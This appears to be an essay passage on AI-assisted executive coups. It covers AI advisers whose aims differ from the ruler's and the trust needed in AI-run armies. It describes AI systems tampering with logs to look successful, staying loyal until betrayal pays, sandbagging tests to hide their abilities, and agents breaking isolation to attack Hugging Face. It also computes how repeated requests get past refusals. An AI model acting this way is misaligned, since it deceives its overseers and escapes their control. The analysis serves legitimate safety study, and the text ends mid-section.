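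Execution is easier to check than planning, but not as easy as the payroll example suggests, because a system may learn to look successful without being successful. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay gave the example of a business that uses AI to write software and judges the AI by its results. The AI might find that it could make its results look better by tampering with the logs and user reports people use to judge it.

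Edelman thought AI would find it very difficult to hide all such tampering. He compared using misaligned AI to employing a very misaligned person. He argued that much of the harm would fall on the employer, who would therefore take serious steps to prevent it. He was unsure, and accepted that his reply would fail if nearly all the harm fell on other people. A disloyal army would certainly harm the president, so she has strong reason to look for tampering, but she can ask fewer people to look for it than a company can.

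Loyalty during an actual coup is harder still to test. People can watch how AI behaves while they control it, but this may not show how it would behave once it controlled them. AI safety writers call this the King Lear problem, after the king who learned how his daughters would treat him only after he gave away his kingdom. If the army's AI would rebel only when it was sure of winning, 300 successful exercises would be no evidence that it would stay loyal in a real coup.

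Davidson is less pessimistic about what tests could show. He told AXRP that a company might develop sophisticated tests for hidden aims and avoid training its AI to pass them. Its leaders could then have good reason to trust the results, even if the same AI had learned to fool outside auditors. A head of state who bought AI from that company would have less reason to trust her own tests, because the company might have trained the AI to pass those too.

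Giving AI only short tasks also doesn't ensure that it has only short-term goals. A system with a long-term goal could do well on short tasks during training so that developers would have no reason to change it. Edelman called this speculative but plausible. He and Barak had suggested that developers might extract useful short-term components from AI with long-term goals, but Edelman later agreed that this would probably be extremely hard.

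AI might betray the president without having planned to. The reader who had discussed human takeovers with Edelman also described an AI that cares only about its score on its current task. It would never work towards seizing power, because the benefit would come too late. But if its normal work gave it enough power to take over the computer that records the score, it might do so immediately. An AI system that runs an army could have many such opportunities.

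The plan being obvious doesn't help the president. If any head of state can see that whoever controls the robots controls the country, so can the AI running them, even if nobody asks its advice. Another reader argued that AI with no advantage in long-term planning would use simple, short-term plans that suited its strengths, such as hacking.

Barak responded to a similar worry by saying that a deceptive AI that planned no better than people would be just one more power-seeking actor in a world that already has them. His response is less reassuring if the president has put that AI in charge of her army.

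### When carrying out orders involves choices

Work that requires quick decisions can still be execution rather than planning. Barak and Edelman count driving a car and trading shares as short-term work, although both require quick decisions, because people can define success in advance. Handing over only the execution becomes difficult when opponents respond in ways the instructions didn't cover.

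Suppose the president's AI system runs the civil service, and a court suspends part of one of her decrees. Five thousand local offices ask what to do. If a person needed six minutes to review each of the AI's answers, reviewing them all would take 500 hours, a full day's work for more than 60 people. Her two confidants could review about 160 answers a day, roughly 3% of the total. The president has to let the AI decide the rest or accept a long delay.

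Together, these answers determine which officials the government confronts, which it leaves alone and in what order, even though none of them is a plan. Those are choices about allies, timing and sequence. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay asked how easily a human with an AI adviser turns into "AI with a human peripheral". The president in this example could end up in that position without ever asking for advice.

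She could limit the AI's discretion with strict rules, such as an instruction to do nothing when in doubt. This would make the AI safer for her to use, but less useful against opponents who acted unexpectedly.

A coup leader may not need every AI system to work. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of the military's AI systems were loyal to her and the rest did nothing. This would leave room for many failures if the systems failed independently. But copies of the same system share the same flaws, so whatever made one copy refuse an order or rebel would probably affect the others.

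Someone also has to design the systems. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, rather than a single AI model that controls every drone and robot directly. He thinks making all of them obey one small group might be too hard. He was discussing a company head who works in secret and has to get past the military's own reviewers.

A president could ask for obedience openly, which removes part of that difficulty. But she would still rely on the people or AI that designed the systems, and on the people who bought and installed them. Davidson thinks some of those buyers and installers might be able to make the systems loyal to them instead of to her.

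Planning is therefore easiest to keep separate from execution when events move slowly. During most of a gradual executive coup, the president and her confidants have weeks or months to make each important choice. In a sudden confrontation, AI may have to act faster than they can follow, which makes the separation hardest to maintain. The president might never face such a confrontation, but a robot army is valuable to her largely because it could win one.

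### Who has the ideas in three scenarios

Imagined AI-enabled takeovers differ in how much of the thinking the AI does. In a short story by Davidson and colleagues, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a centralised US government AI project in the 2030s. He has replaced his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and he fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. His AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He agrees, the armed forces adopt the systems, and he eventually uses them to seize power.

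In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the chief executive of a leading AI company fears that the government will push him aside, and he wonders whether he could make the company's AI secretly loyal to him. He lacks the technical skill and isn't comfortable asking his engineers, so he discusses the idea with an AI system. It judges the idea feasible and later carries it out on his orders. He puts off deciding how to use the loyal AI.

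AI then supplies more and more of the strategy. It dissuades members of a government oversight committee from taking more power for themselves. It decides with the chief executive when to deal with rival companies. It also manages how gradually the public learns who is really in charge.

| Scenario | Who thinks of making AI loyal | Who works out how to do it | Who directs what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
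| Dr Reeves | His AI adviser | AI systems | Reeves |
| Robot army | The head of state | The head of state | The head of state |
| Company chief executive | The chief executive | AI systems | The chief executive, increasingly with AI |

All three plans depend on AI that is loyal to one person, and in two of them a human comes up with the idea. In the third, Reeves's adviser proposes it, but Davidson and colleagues had already thought of it themselves. AI is needed in these stories mostly for technical work. Reeves and the chief executive need it to create a hidden loyalty, while the head of state can demand loyalty openly.

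This is weak evidence that AI strategy would add little. People wrote the scenarios, so none of them can contain a plan no person could have thought of. The scenarios are also not independent, since the AI Futures Project drew heavily on the Forethought report and thanked Davidson and Finnveden for their feedback.

The chief executive still has to trust AI even though he takes part in the planning. The AI Futures Project assumes that developers succeed in giving AI the goals they intend, but that nobody can confidently check what its goals are. It acknowledges that these assumptions are in tension and that the first may well be false. It notes that a takeover with loyal AI would look basically identical from the outside to one in which AI exploited the chief executive and later turned on him. He might therefore have to be "unreasonably confident" to go ahead, which the group suggests could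 deter some people.

Members of the group put the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%. Those guesses assume that the world avoids an AI takeover.

A successful coup might not show that the AI can be trusted. Finnveden suggested that if AI took over a country and handed power to the person who had asked for it, this would be evidence that alignment was going well. Another participant in the discussion replied that misaligned AI might keep using a human leader as long as the leader was useful. Finnveden agreed that a leader could believe they were in charge even though the AI was almost certain to win in the end.

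### How much extra trust an AI planner needs

How much the president has to trust AI depends more on who controls the weapons than on who makes the plan. If AI handles paperwork and people still command the army, she can plan with her confidants and trust AI very little. But she needs commanders who will support her, and Bolsonaro did not have them. If AI runs the army, she has to trust it even if she and her confidants made every plan.

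In that case, an AI planner may add less risk than it seems to. Suppose the army's AI has a 10% chance of betraying her. If her adviser runs on the same model, and that model would betray her in both roles or in neither, taking its advice adds no risk. If the adviser comes from another developer and has an independent 10% chance of betraying her, her total risk rises to 19%, and keeping the planning human would avoid the extra 9 percentage points.

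These figures count every betrayal as equally harmful and equally likely to succeed. In practice, the army's AI may have little chance to betray her until the robots are in place, while an adviser can influence her decisions from the start.

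## How a misaligned adviser could mislead a ruler

An adviser has influence because it knows things the ruler doesn't. The ruler can simply follow its recommendations if they both want the same outcome. But if she knows they want different outcomes, she has to discount its advice, and so loses useful information along with the distortions.

### What advice is worth when aims differ

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a sender who knows the facts and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that when the two sides' preferences differ, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that the messages become more informative as those preferences become more similar.

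For example, suppose the fictional president has to choose when in the coming year to call a vote in the legislature. Time runs from 0 (today) to 1 (a year from now), and every date is equally likely to be the best one for her. Her AI adviser knows the best date and she doesn't. Her loss is the square of the distance between the date she picks and the best date, so missing by twice as much is four times as bad. The adviser wants the vote to happen later than her best date by an amount b, perhaps because a delay would let the adviser spread to more ministries. Here b is 0.1, or about five weeks, and she knows that the adviser wants a delay of this length.

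If she believed any date it named, the adviser would name one five weeks too late. She would therefore subtract five weeks, so the adviser would add ten, and so on. No exact date is believable, but a vaguer message can be. The adviser can tell her "early" or "late", and she then picks the middle of the range that the word covers. If the boundary between the two ranges is at a, an adviser who knows that the best date is exactly a must be indifferent between the two words. Its own preferred date, a + b, then lies halfway between the two dates she might pick:

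a + b = ½ × (a/2 + (1 + a)/2), which gives a = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the boundary between "early" and "late" is at 0.3, or about week 16. She calls the vote in week 8 if she hears "early" and in week 34 if she hears "late". The adviser has no reason to lie. If the best date is week 10, the adviser would prefer week 15, which is closer to week 8 than to week 34, so it tells her "early".

The year is too short for a third range. Each range has to be 4b, or 0.4 years, longer than the one before it, so three ranges would need more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 years. A range of length L adds L³/12 to her expected loss, so the total for two ranges is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no advice, she would pick the middle of the year and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If she let the adviser set the date, it would always be 0.1 years too late, and she would lose only 0.1² = 0.01.

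| Difference in aims (b) | Number of ranges | Loss if she consults | Loss if she hands over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

At b = 0.1, the ruler's typical error is about 15 weeks without advice, 9 weeks with it and 5 weeks if the adviser decides. Once b reaches 0.25, the "early" range disappears and she learns nothing from the adviser, even though it knows the exact answer.

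Mistrust hurts the ruler even when her adviser is faithful. Suppose the adviser shares her aims, but she still believes that b is 0.1 and picks week 8 or week 34. The adviser can only choose whichever word does her less harm, and her expected loss is still about 0.026. She gets the full strategic advantage of a faithful AI planner only if she can tell that it is faithful.

The ruler's mistrust also hurts the adviser, which would do better if she used most of what it knows. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender tells the receiver only which range the truth falls in, so more ranges generally mean more precise advice. They found that, before the sender learns the facts, both sides prefer the arrangement with the most ranges. A misaligned adviser therefore has a reason to make its aims seem closer to the ruler's than they are.

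### When handing over beats asking

In the table, handing over the decision beats consulting the adviser in every row but the last. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows more generally that a principal does better by giving control to a better-informed agent than by asking for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty.

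In the president's example, handing over the decision is better when b is below about 0.29 (b² < 1/12). Between 0.25 and about 0.29, the advice is worthless, but the adviser's decision is still better than her guess. If the best date could fall anywhere in the next two years instead of one, the limit would double to about 0.58 years. A ruler who understands her situation poorly therefore has more reason to let an imperfectly aligned AI decide. In Egorov and Sonin's model of viziers, weak rulers had the worst human advisers, and some of these rulers might be in this position.

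A ruler might hope to protect herself by letting the AI decide while keeping a veto. Dessein finds that a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest with the agent is extreme. An agent that expects a refusal may propose something acceptable instead of what it thinks best, so its proposals reveal less of what it knows.

He also shows that a principal may do best by giving control to an intermediary. Suppose the adviser's bias is 0.3, so that consulting it is useless to the president and letting it decide is worse than guessing. She could let her chief of staff consult it and choose the date. If he also prefers some delay, with a bias of 0.15, his preferences are close enough to the adviser's for him to get useful information from it, and close enough to hers for him to use that information fairly well. Her expected loss then falls from 0.083 to about 0.066.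 A confidant who shares some of the AI's bias can thus be more useful to her than a perfectly loyal one.

Asking an adviser can still be better than handing over the decision when the adviser has to choose what to investigate. Deimen and Szalay (2017, later published in the *American Economic Review* as *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*) study an expert who chooses what to learn. If the expert will make the decision, he learns what is best for himself and does it. If he has to persuade someone else, he knows that she will discount advice based on such research. In some cases he therefore gathers information that is equally useful to both of them, and consulting him is better than letting him decide. An AI adviser that researches a question before answering it is more like this expert than like one who already knows the best date.

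These results don't mean that the president should hand her plan to an AI. In her example, the adviser calls a vote at most five weeks late, and she can make the next decision herself. But an AI that wanted to rule in her place could use one decision to stop her from making any more. She is also unlikely to know how large its bias b is. If she thinks b is probably 0.1 but might be 1, handing over the plan becomes worse than guessing once the chance that b is 1 exceeds about 7%.

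### Why a good record may not be reassuring

The president could try to learn the adviser's aims from its past advice. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Words alone can't show reliability, so the other person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or doing useful work. But Sobel also describes when that person benefits from exploiting the credibility they have built.

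A hostile adviser has reason to deceive a ruler when it would gain more from lying now than from keeping her trust. Suppose she consults it every month and will dismiss it after one lie. A lie about a routine question is worth 1 to the adviser, but in two years she will ask about a confrontation with the court, and a lie then would be worth 50. Even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that she will still trust it by then, waiting is worth 5 on average, compared with 1 for lying today. The adviser will therefore give her good advice until the stakes are high.

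How much a ruler can learn about an AI adviser's loyalty from its record depends on how often a hostile adviser would give good routine advice. Suppose she starts with a 10% suspicion that it is hostile. If a hostile adviser would give good routine advice 95% of the time, 50 good answers in a row reduce her suspicion to less than 1%. If it would always give good routine advice, her suspicion should stay at 10% however many good answers it gives. The record would still show that the adviser was competent, and might persuade her to rely on it more.

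Salonen and Wiberg (1987) worked through a political example in *Reputation Pays*. In each of five periods, a board appoints either a safe candidate, who is worth 0.5 to it, or a more capable one, who is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he doesn't. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the more capable candidate shares its preferences, so if it were appointing someone for just one period, it would choose the safe candidate.

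The board appoints the abler candidate for at least the first four of five periods. He follows its policy for the first three, whatever his real preferences are, because he wants to keep the job. If he is disloyal, he has a 50% chance of abandoning the policy in the fourth period and will abandon it in the fifth if he still has the job. By then the board either knows that he is disloyal or thinks there is a 50% chance that he is loyal.

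The board can expect a total of about 4.2 from this, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. Salonen and Wiberg suggest that a sufficiently attractive post can keep able revolutionaries quiet for a long time. A misaligned AI might similarly serve the president well for years, as long as it valued its position.

The board benefits because it knows which period is last and can return to the safe candidate for it. The president could similarly take AI advice on routine matters and turn to her confidants for the confrontation with the court. But she wanted an AI planner largely for decisions like that one, so if she relies on it only when little is at stake, she gives up much of the strategic advantage she hoped for.

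Even a loyal AI adviser may distort its advice to keep a ruler's trust. Suppose her best course is to let AI run another ministry, which a disloyal AI would also recommend. A loyal AI might advise against it if it expected the recommendation to make her suspicious. She would then get worse advice because she was looking for signs of betrayal.

Unlike an employer judging a human candidate, the president can test the same AI system on many invented crises, including ones where it would have a lot to gain by deceiving her. This would expose a deceptive adviser that couldn't tell the invented crises from the real one. An adviser that could tell them apart would still pose the King Lear problem, because it could behave honestly in the tests and deceive her in the real crisis.

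### When betrayal would pay

A hostile adviser waits to act only if it cares about what happens later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a framework for when an AI system would rationally try to take over the world. He notes that the framework also applies to lesser forms of power-seeking, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

He divides the requirements into three groups. First, the system must be able to make plans, act on them consistently and understand the world well enough to see how it could gain power. Second, it must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes has no reason to take over the world if that would take longer. Third, its incentives must favour the attempt over the best peaceful alternative.

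An adviser that is good at planning a power grab will probably meet the requirements about planning and understanding, because it has to know how people gain and lose power and keep a plan coherent for years. It doesn't have to care about the distant future, since it could forecast the president's prospects in 2030 without caring what happens then. But if developers train AI by rewarding it for achieving things over long periods, it may come to care about long-term results. AI that works on short tasks is safer in this respect, though it could still have long-term goals.

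The incentives depend on how much the AI would value a successful betrayal, how much it dislikes the actions needed, its chance of success, how bad failure would be, and how well it would do by staying loyal. A simple way to combine these is to let S be the value of success to the AI after subtracting its dislike of the means, F the value of failure and W the value of continued loyalty. If S is greater than F, betrayal pays when its chance of success, p, satisfies

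p > (W − F) / (S − F).

In an example with invented values, the AI gets 100 from a successful betrayal, 60 from staying loyal and 0 from a failed betrayal, so it betrays the president only if its chance of success is above 60%. If training has made it dislike deception enough to lower the value of a successful betrayal to 70, the threshold rises to about 86%. If it expects her to replace it after she wins, so that loyalty is worth only 30, the threshold falls to 30% without the dislike of deception and about 43% with it.

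Carlsmith thinks the usual arguments about AI takeover depend heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure, and if it had scruples about one method, it could use another. A weaker AI would have to consider what it might lose if it failed. Because it would also have few routes to power, fairly imprecise training against deception or harm might be enough to stop it.

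A power grab could remove some of these restraints. Finnveden's argument about the trust a coup leader has to place in AI implies that p will be higher, because fewer people can check what the AI does. The AI may also have less to lose if it fails. A company that catches its AI deceiving it can call in the developer, outside experts or the police, but if the president did so, she would have to explain what she had been asking the AI to do. However, a victorious president could offer an AI adviser a more secure position than any company could, which would make loyalty more attractive.

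One objection to this argument is that people also live among others who don't share their values, and very few of them try to seize power by force. Most people do better by trading, voting and obeying the law. The same could be true of AI systems in a stable society with working courts. That possibility is less reassuring for a president who is dismantling the court, because she is weakening the institutions that make peaceful behaviour the better option.

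The adviser could betray the president without taking her place. It could tilt its advice slightly to gain more resources or freedom, as in the example of the late vote, and if she noticed, she might think it had made an honest mistake. Suppose loyalty is still worth 60 to the AI, while tilted advice is worth 65 if she doesn't notice and 58 if she does. The AI then does better by tilting its advice if the chance of escaping notice is above about 29%. So an AI that would never risk open rebellion might still give advice that served its own ends.

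### Whether confidants could check the plan

The president could ask her chief of staff and her lawyer to review the AI's proposals before she acts on them. How well they could do this depends on the kind of plan the AI gives them. Barak and Edelman distinguish two ways a company could use AI for strategy.

With an AI adviser, people make the decisions. The AI simulates what might happen, perhaps suggests a course of action, and explains how it would improve something they can measure. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. Managers can judge whether that makes sense and see within a year whether market share has risen.

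An AI chief executive would choose a whole long-term strategy. No short explanation would show why the strategy was good, some of its steps would make no visible progress, and the company would benefit only if it followed the strategy to the end, so people would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman compare this with a chess program that sacrifices its queen. The only full explanation for the sacrifice may be an enormous tree of possible moves and replies.

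They think AI could plausibly be useful as an adviser, but see little or no evidence that strategies as elaborate as the chief executive's would work in an unpredictable world. They also doubt that sensible company boards would trust an AI this way, since people already disagree about how to judge human chief executives. They acknowledge that an AI chief executive might instead have superhuman intuition, making excellent decisions it couldn't explain, but they found no support for this in the AI successes of their time.

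A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that AI would need to find only one elaborate strategy with a large advantage. This is a fair criticism of any claim that no such strategy exists, but a ruler would also need to recognise that the strategy was good. If an AI advises a president to give up control of the electoral commission now because this will help her in three years, she can't tell whether the sacrifice would help her or the AI is betraying her.

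If a ruler's confidants accept only AI advice they can understand, they protect her from some betrayals but also rule out the plans human strategists would be least likely to find. AI could still help by finding good plans that people had overlooked, since checking a plan is often easier than inventing it. How much of AI's strategic advantage she would keep depends on how many of the best plans people can understand.

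A misaligned adviser's explanations can also mislead, because it can choose the arguments most likely to convince the ruler's confidants. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as its accurate ones. Explanations help most when the confidants can check them independently. The lawyer can find out whether a statute contains the clause the AI cited, but not whether the AI's prediction about the court is right.

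Suppose the AI proposes 100 plans, of which 20 secretly serve its own aims. The ruler's confidants approve 80% of the good plans and reject 60% of the bad ones. That leaves 64 good plans and 8 bad ones, so the share of bad plans falls from 20% to about 11%, but the confidants have also rejected 16 good plans. Now suppose the AI designs the bad plans to look as convincing as the good ones, and the confidants approve 80% of both. The share of bad plans stays at 20%, and the confidants still reject 16 good plans.

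Experiments on human-AI teams give another reason for caution. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI, and the two together on the same task. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks tended to show gains. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

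If this holds for political planning, the confidants' review would do the most damage when the AI was a much better planner than they were, because they would overrule good advice and accept bad advice. But these experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, on tasks where researchers could score the answers, and did not test whether people could catch an AI working against them. The president might accept somewhat worse plans in return for protection from betrayal.

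Human partners eventually had nothing to add to the play of chess programs, and Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for human-computer teams since AlphaZero appeared and the programs became much stronger. But a chess program has no reason to lose on purpose, so nobody needed a human partner to check its loyalty. A player who was unsure about a program could also test it in thousands of games, because each game has a clear result after a few hours. The president's confidants may be unable to improve her plan and still be her only protection against an adviser that is working against her.

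### Model failures in 2026

By 2026, AI systems had acted outside their instructions in ways their developers took seriously. The best-documented case began in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

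These agents worked together for days on something nobody had authorised, which makes it harder to argue that unwanted coordination between AI systems is purely hypothetical. But METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. That is a short-term aim connected with their task, and it shows no sign of a plan to gain political power or to win people's trust and betray them later.

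An AI adviser could mislead the president without any plan to replace her. If training had led it to seek good ratings, and she rated its advice, it might tell her what she wanted to hear. A forecast that the court would back down could please her for months before it turned out to be wrong. Unlike an adviser waiting for the right moment to betray her, this one would also distort its advice on routine questions, so its past advice would reveal more about whether she could trust it.

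In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). This is evidence that a leading developer could not yet make a new model respect limits consistently, and that testing can find such failures before release, at least when testers can see the model overstep.

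Both cases concern actions, so they are more relevant to execution than to advice. A president who put similar systems in charge of her ministries or army would have good reason to worry that they might exceed their orders. Neither case shows a model deliberately giving bad strategic advice to someone who relied on it.

The absence of such cases is only weak evidence that AI advice is honest, because bad advice is harder to detect than a break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If an AI system had instead advised a government to delay a vote by five weeks, and the government had then lost, there would have been no break-in to investigate. The government would have known only that it lost, which might have happened anyway.

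## Who has access to AI advice

Even an honest AI adviser may not help a president much against a court that has one too. Davidson told the podcast AXRP that AI could give a leader a big strategic advantage in an executive coup if the leader could deny similar AI to the other side. Davidson and colleagues write that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check.

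### When both sides have an adviser

The toy model of skill and luck gives an idea of how much of the advantage would cancel. Suppose again that the president and her opponents are evenly matched when both use human planners, and that an AI planner adds 2 to the skill of any side that uses it.

| President's planners | Opponents' planners | Her chance if luck is small (s = 1) | Her chance if luck is large (s = 5) |
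|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 50% | 50% |
| AI | Human | 92% | 61% |
| AI | AI | 50% | 50% |
| Human | AI | 8% | 39% |

If both sides use AI, her chance of success is the same as if neither did, so AI hasn't made the power grab any easier. But she still has a strong reason to use it. When luck is small, she has a 50% chance against opponents with AI if she uses it too, and only 8% if she relies on human planners, so her strategic edge from AI advice is still 42 percentage points. The edge is also decisive against these opponents, because she won't make the attempt unless her chance is at least 25%. If her opponents had human planners, she would go ahead even without AI.

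A president who distrusts AI is therefore worse off when her opponents use it. She has to choose between using an adviser that might betray her and entering a contest she will probably lose, so she may decide not to attempt the power grab. This dilemma is less severe when luck plays a large part, because she still has a 39% chance of winning with human planners.

The court could get bad advice from its AI too, but its judges can openly ask outside lawyers and rival experts for a second opinion without risking prison.

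### Why defenders may gain less from the same AI

Filan asked in the AXRP interview why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop someone who was using it to do harm. One answer is that their AI might be worse. He also pointed out that if a president's control of military AI is arguably legal, the people resisting her would at some point be the ones staging a coup. Better advice doesn't solve that problem, because even an AI that told a court exactly what she was doing might have no lawful response to recommend.

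The president also chooses when to act, so she can spend months preparing one move while her opponents have to prepare for many. Secrecy helps her less than it would help a group of officers, because she takes her steps openly and has to hide only their purpose.

Even a good AI system might have trouble distinguishing a power grab from ordinary government for the court. Suppose that one in 50 government measures is part of a power grab, and that the court's AI flags 90% of those measures and 10% of the innocent ones. Only about 16% of its warnings would be correct. The court would mostly obstruct ordinary government if it acted on every warning, but might act too late if it waited for proof.

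Defenders have to coordinate as well. Davidson told AXRP that most officers might oppose a coup without knowing they were the majority, because asking each other is dangerous. Suppose ten officers each have an AI adviser that correctly estimates that eight of them oppose the coup. Each officer still has to guess whether the others have seen a similar estimate, believe it and will act on it. A public statement by a respected general could achieve more than these private estimates. The president also needs officials to follow her, but she can settle her plan with two people in a room.

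Defenders may also be slow to start using AI. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos argues that, unlike a hospital, a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week. The same article gives a counterexample, Hugging Face, which used the freely available model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. But Hugging Face is a technology company, and a constitutional court probably adopts new tools more like a hospital does.

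A delay in the rival's access to AI advice matters less in a long contest than in a short one. Suppose the struggle lasts 48 monthly rounds, luck is large in each round (s = 5) and the results add up. If only the president has an AI planner, and it adds 2 to her skill in every round, she wins about 97% of the time. Her chance falls to 69% if the court gets an equally good planner after a year, and to 60% if it gets one after six months. A permanent lead a quarter as large would also give her 69%, so even a small lead can be valuable if the court never catches up. The calculation overstates the court's chances if she uses the first year to replace its judges.

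Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers share their most advanced capabilities with several independent groups, and that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as in the executive. These measures would shorten the delay, though a legislature that the president's party controls might not use them.

### How far behind the freely available models are

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

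The four-month figure depends on a lenient test. For each day, Epoch AI looked for the most recent leading closed model that the best open-weight model had plausibly matched. It counted a match if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of comparisons that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. When it required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

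Epoch AI also measured the gap in capability and found that open-weight models were 8 points behind on average (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) on its index, which combines many benchmarks. That is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight and a half months apart.

The true gap is probably larger. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. It also notes that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

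Estimates for cyber skills are similar. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, at 6 to 7 months.

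None of these figures measures political planning, and AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other skills. A lag of a few months matters more if AI is still improving at the relevant skill. In Metaculus's contests, AI forecasters went from clearly behind the professionals to nearly level in about a year, so a model six months out of date might have been noticeably worse. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that skilled people already forecast politics nearly as well as possible, old and new models will soon forecast about equally well, and the lag will hardly matter.

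The court would not normally need an open-weight model, since it can subscribe to the same closed model as the president. Open-weight models would matter most if the president or the developer cut off that subscription, because users can run them privately and the developer can't withdraw them. They can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long cyber test cost about $85 with leading closed models from a few months earlier, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable on that test.

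### Models the public cannot use

A larger gap could open between the public and the people a developer allows to use its best model. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to its own staff, a small set of customers and the members of Project Glasswing, which include Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. These companies use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

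These restrictions cover hacking and don't give anyone exclusive access to political advice. A judge could still ask the public version of Astra about constitutional law. But the restrictions show that a company can choose a few organisations and give them a capability that everyone else lacks. If a future model were far better than people at political strategy, its developer might face the same choice about who could use it.

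Giving defenders early access to AI would probably help less in politics than in cybersecurity. AISI says the lag of open-weight models behind the best closed systems gives cyber defenders with access to those systems a chance to prepare. A software company that finds a weakness can fix it alone, but a legislature that used AI to find gaps in the constitution would need votes to close them, and the president's allies could vote against it.

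Companies can also keep a model to themselves. Davidson told AXRP that a company has exclusive access to its own AI by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene substantially in the AI's development to get the same access. The fictional president may therefore start behind the company that supplies her AI. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, so she might not know how far behind she is. They add that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests to hide its ability from outsiders.

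### What developers' rules forbid

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and some of these rules would stop a model from advising the president. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models. Under these rules, Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes this passage.

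Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse openly. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't helping, and it shouldn't secretly do a worse job. If Claude follows these rules, the president will know she has to look elsewhere for a planner. Secret sabotage might deter her more, because she could never be sure that a plan was sound, but it would also give every honest user a reason to distrust Claude's advice.

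In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits not to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance, manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes". The spec's highest-level rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, mostly forbid things such as breaking the law or contributing to a catastrophe. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging morality for everyone.

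In a gradual executive coup, a rule against breaking the law may not apply if each of the president's steps looks lawful. A rule against illegitimate power could apply, but the model would have to judge what was legitimate, possibly while the court and the president disagreed. This broader rule protects against more power grabs but makes the model more likely to misjudge ordinary politics.

Published rules show what a developer intends, but its models may not always follow them. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that the models it had released did not yet fully reflect its *Model Spec*. Even a high refusal rate may not be enough, because users can repeat a request. A model that refused an improper request nine times in ten, independently each time, would have about an 88% chance of complying at least once in 20 attempts. In AISI's cyber tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task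 and then did it after a few more attempts.

### Where refusal would leave the president

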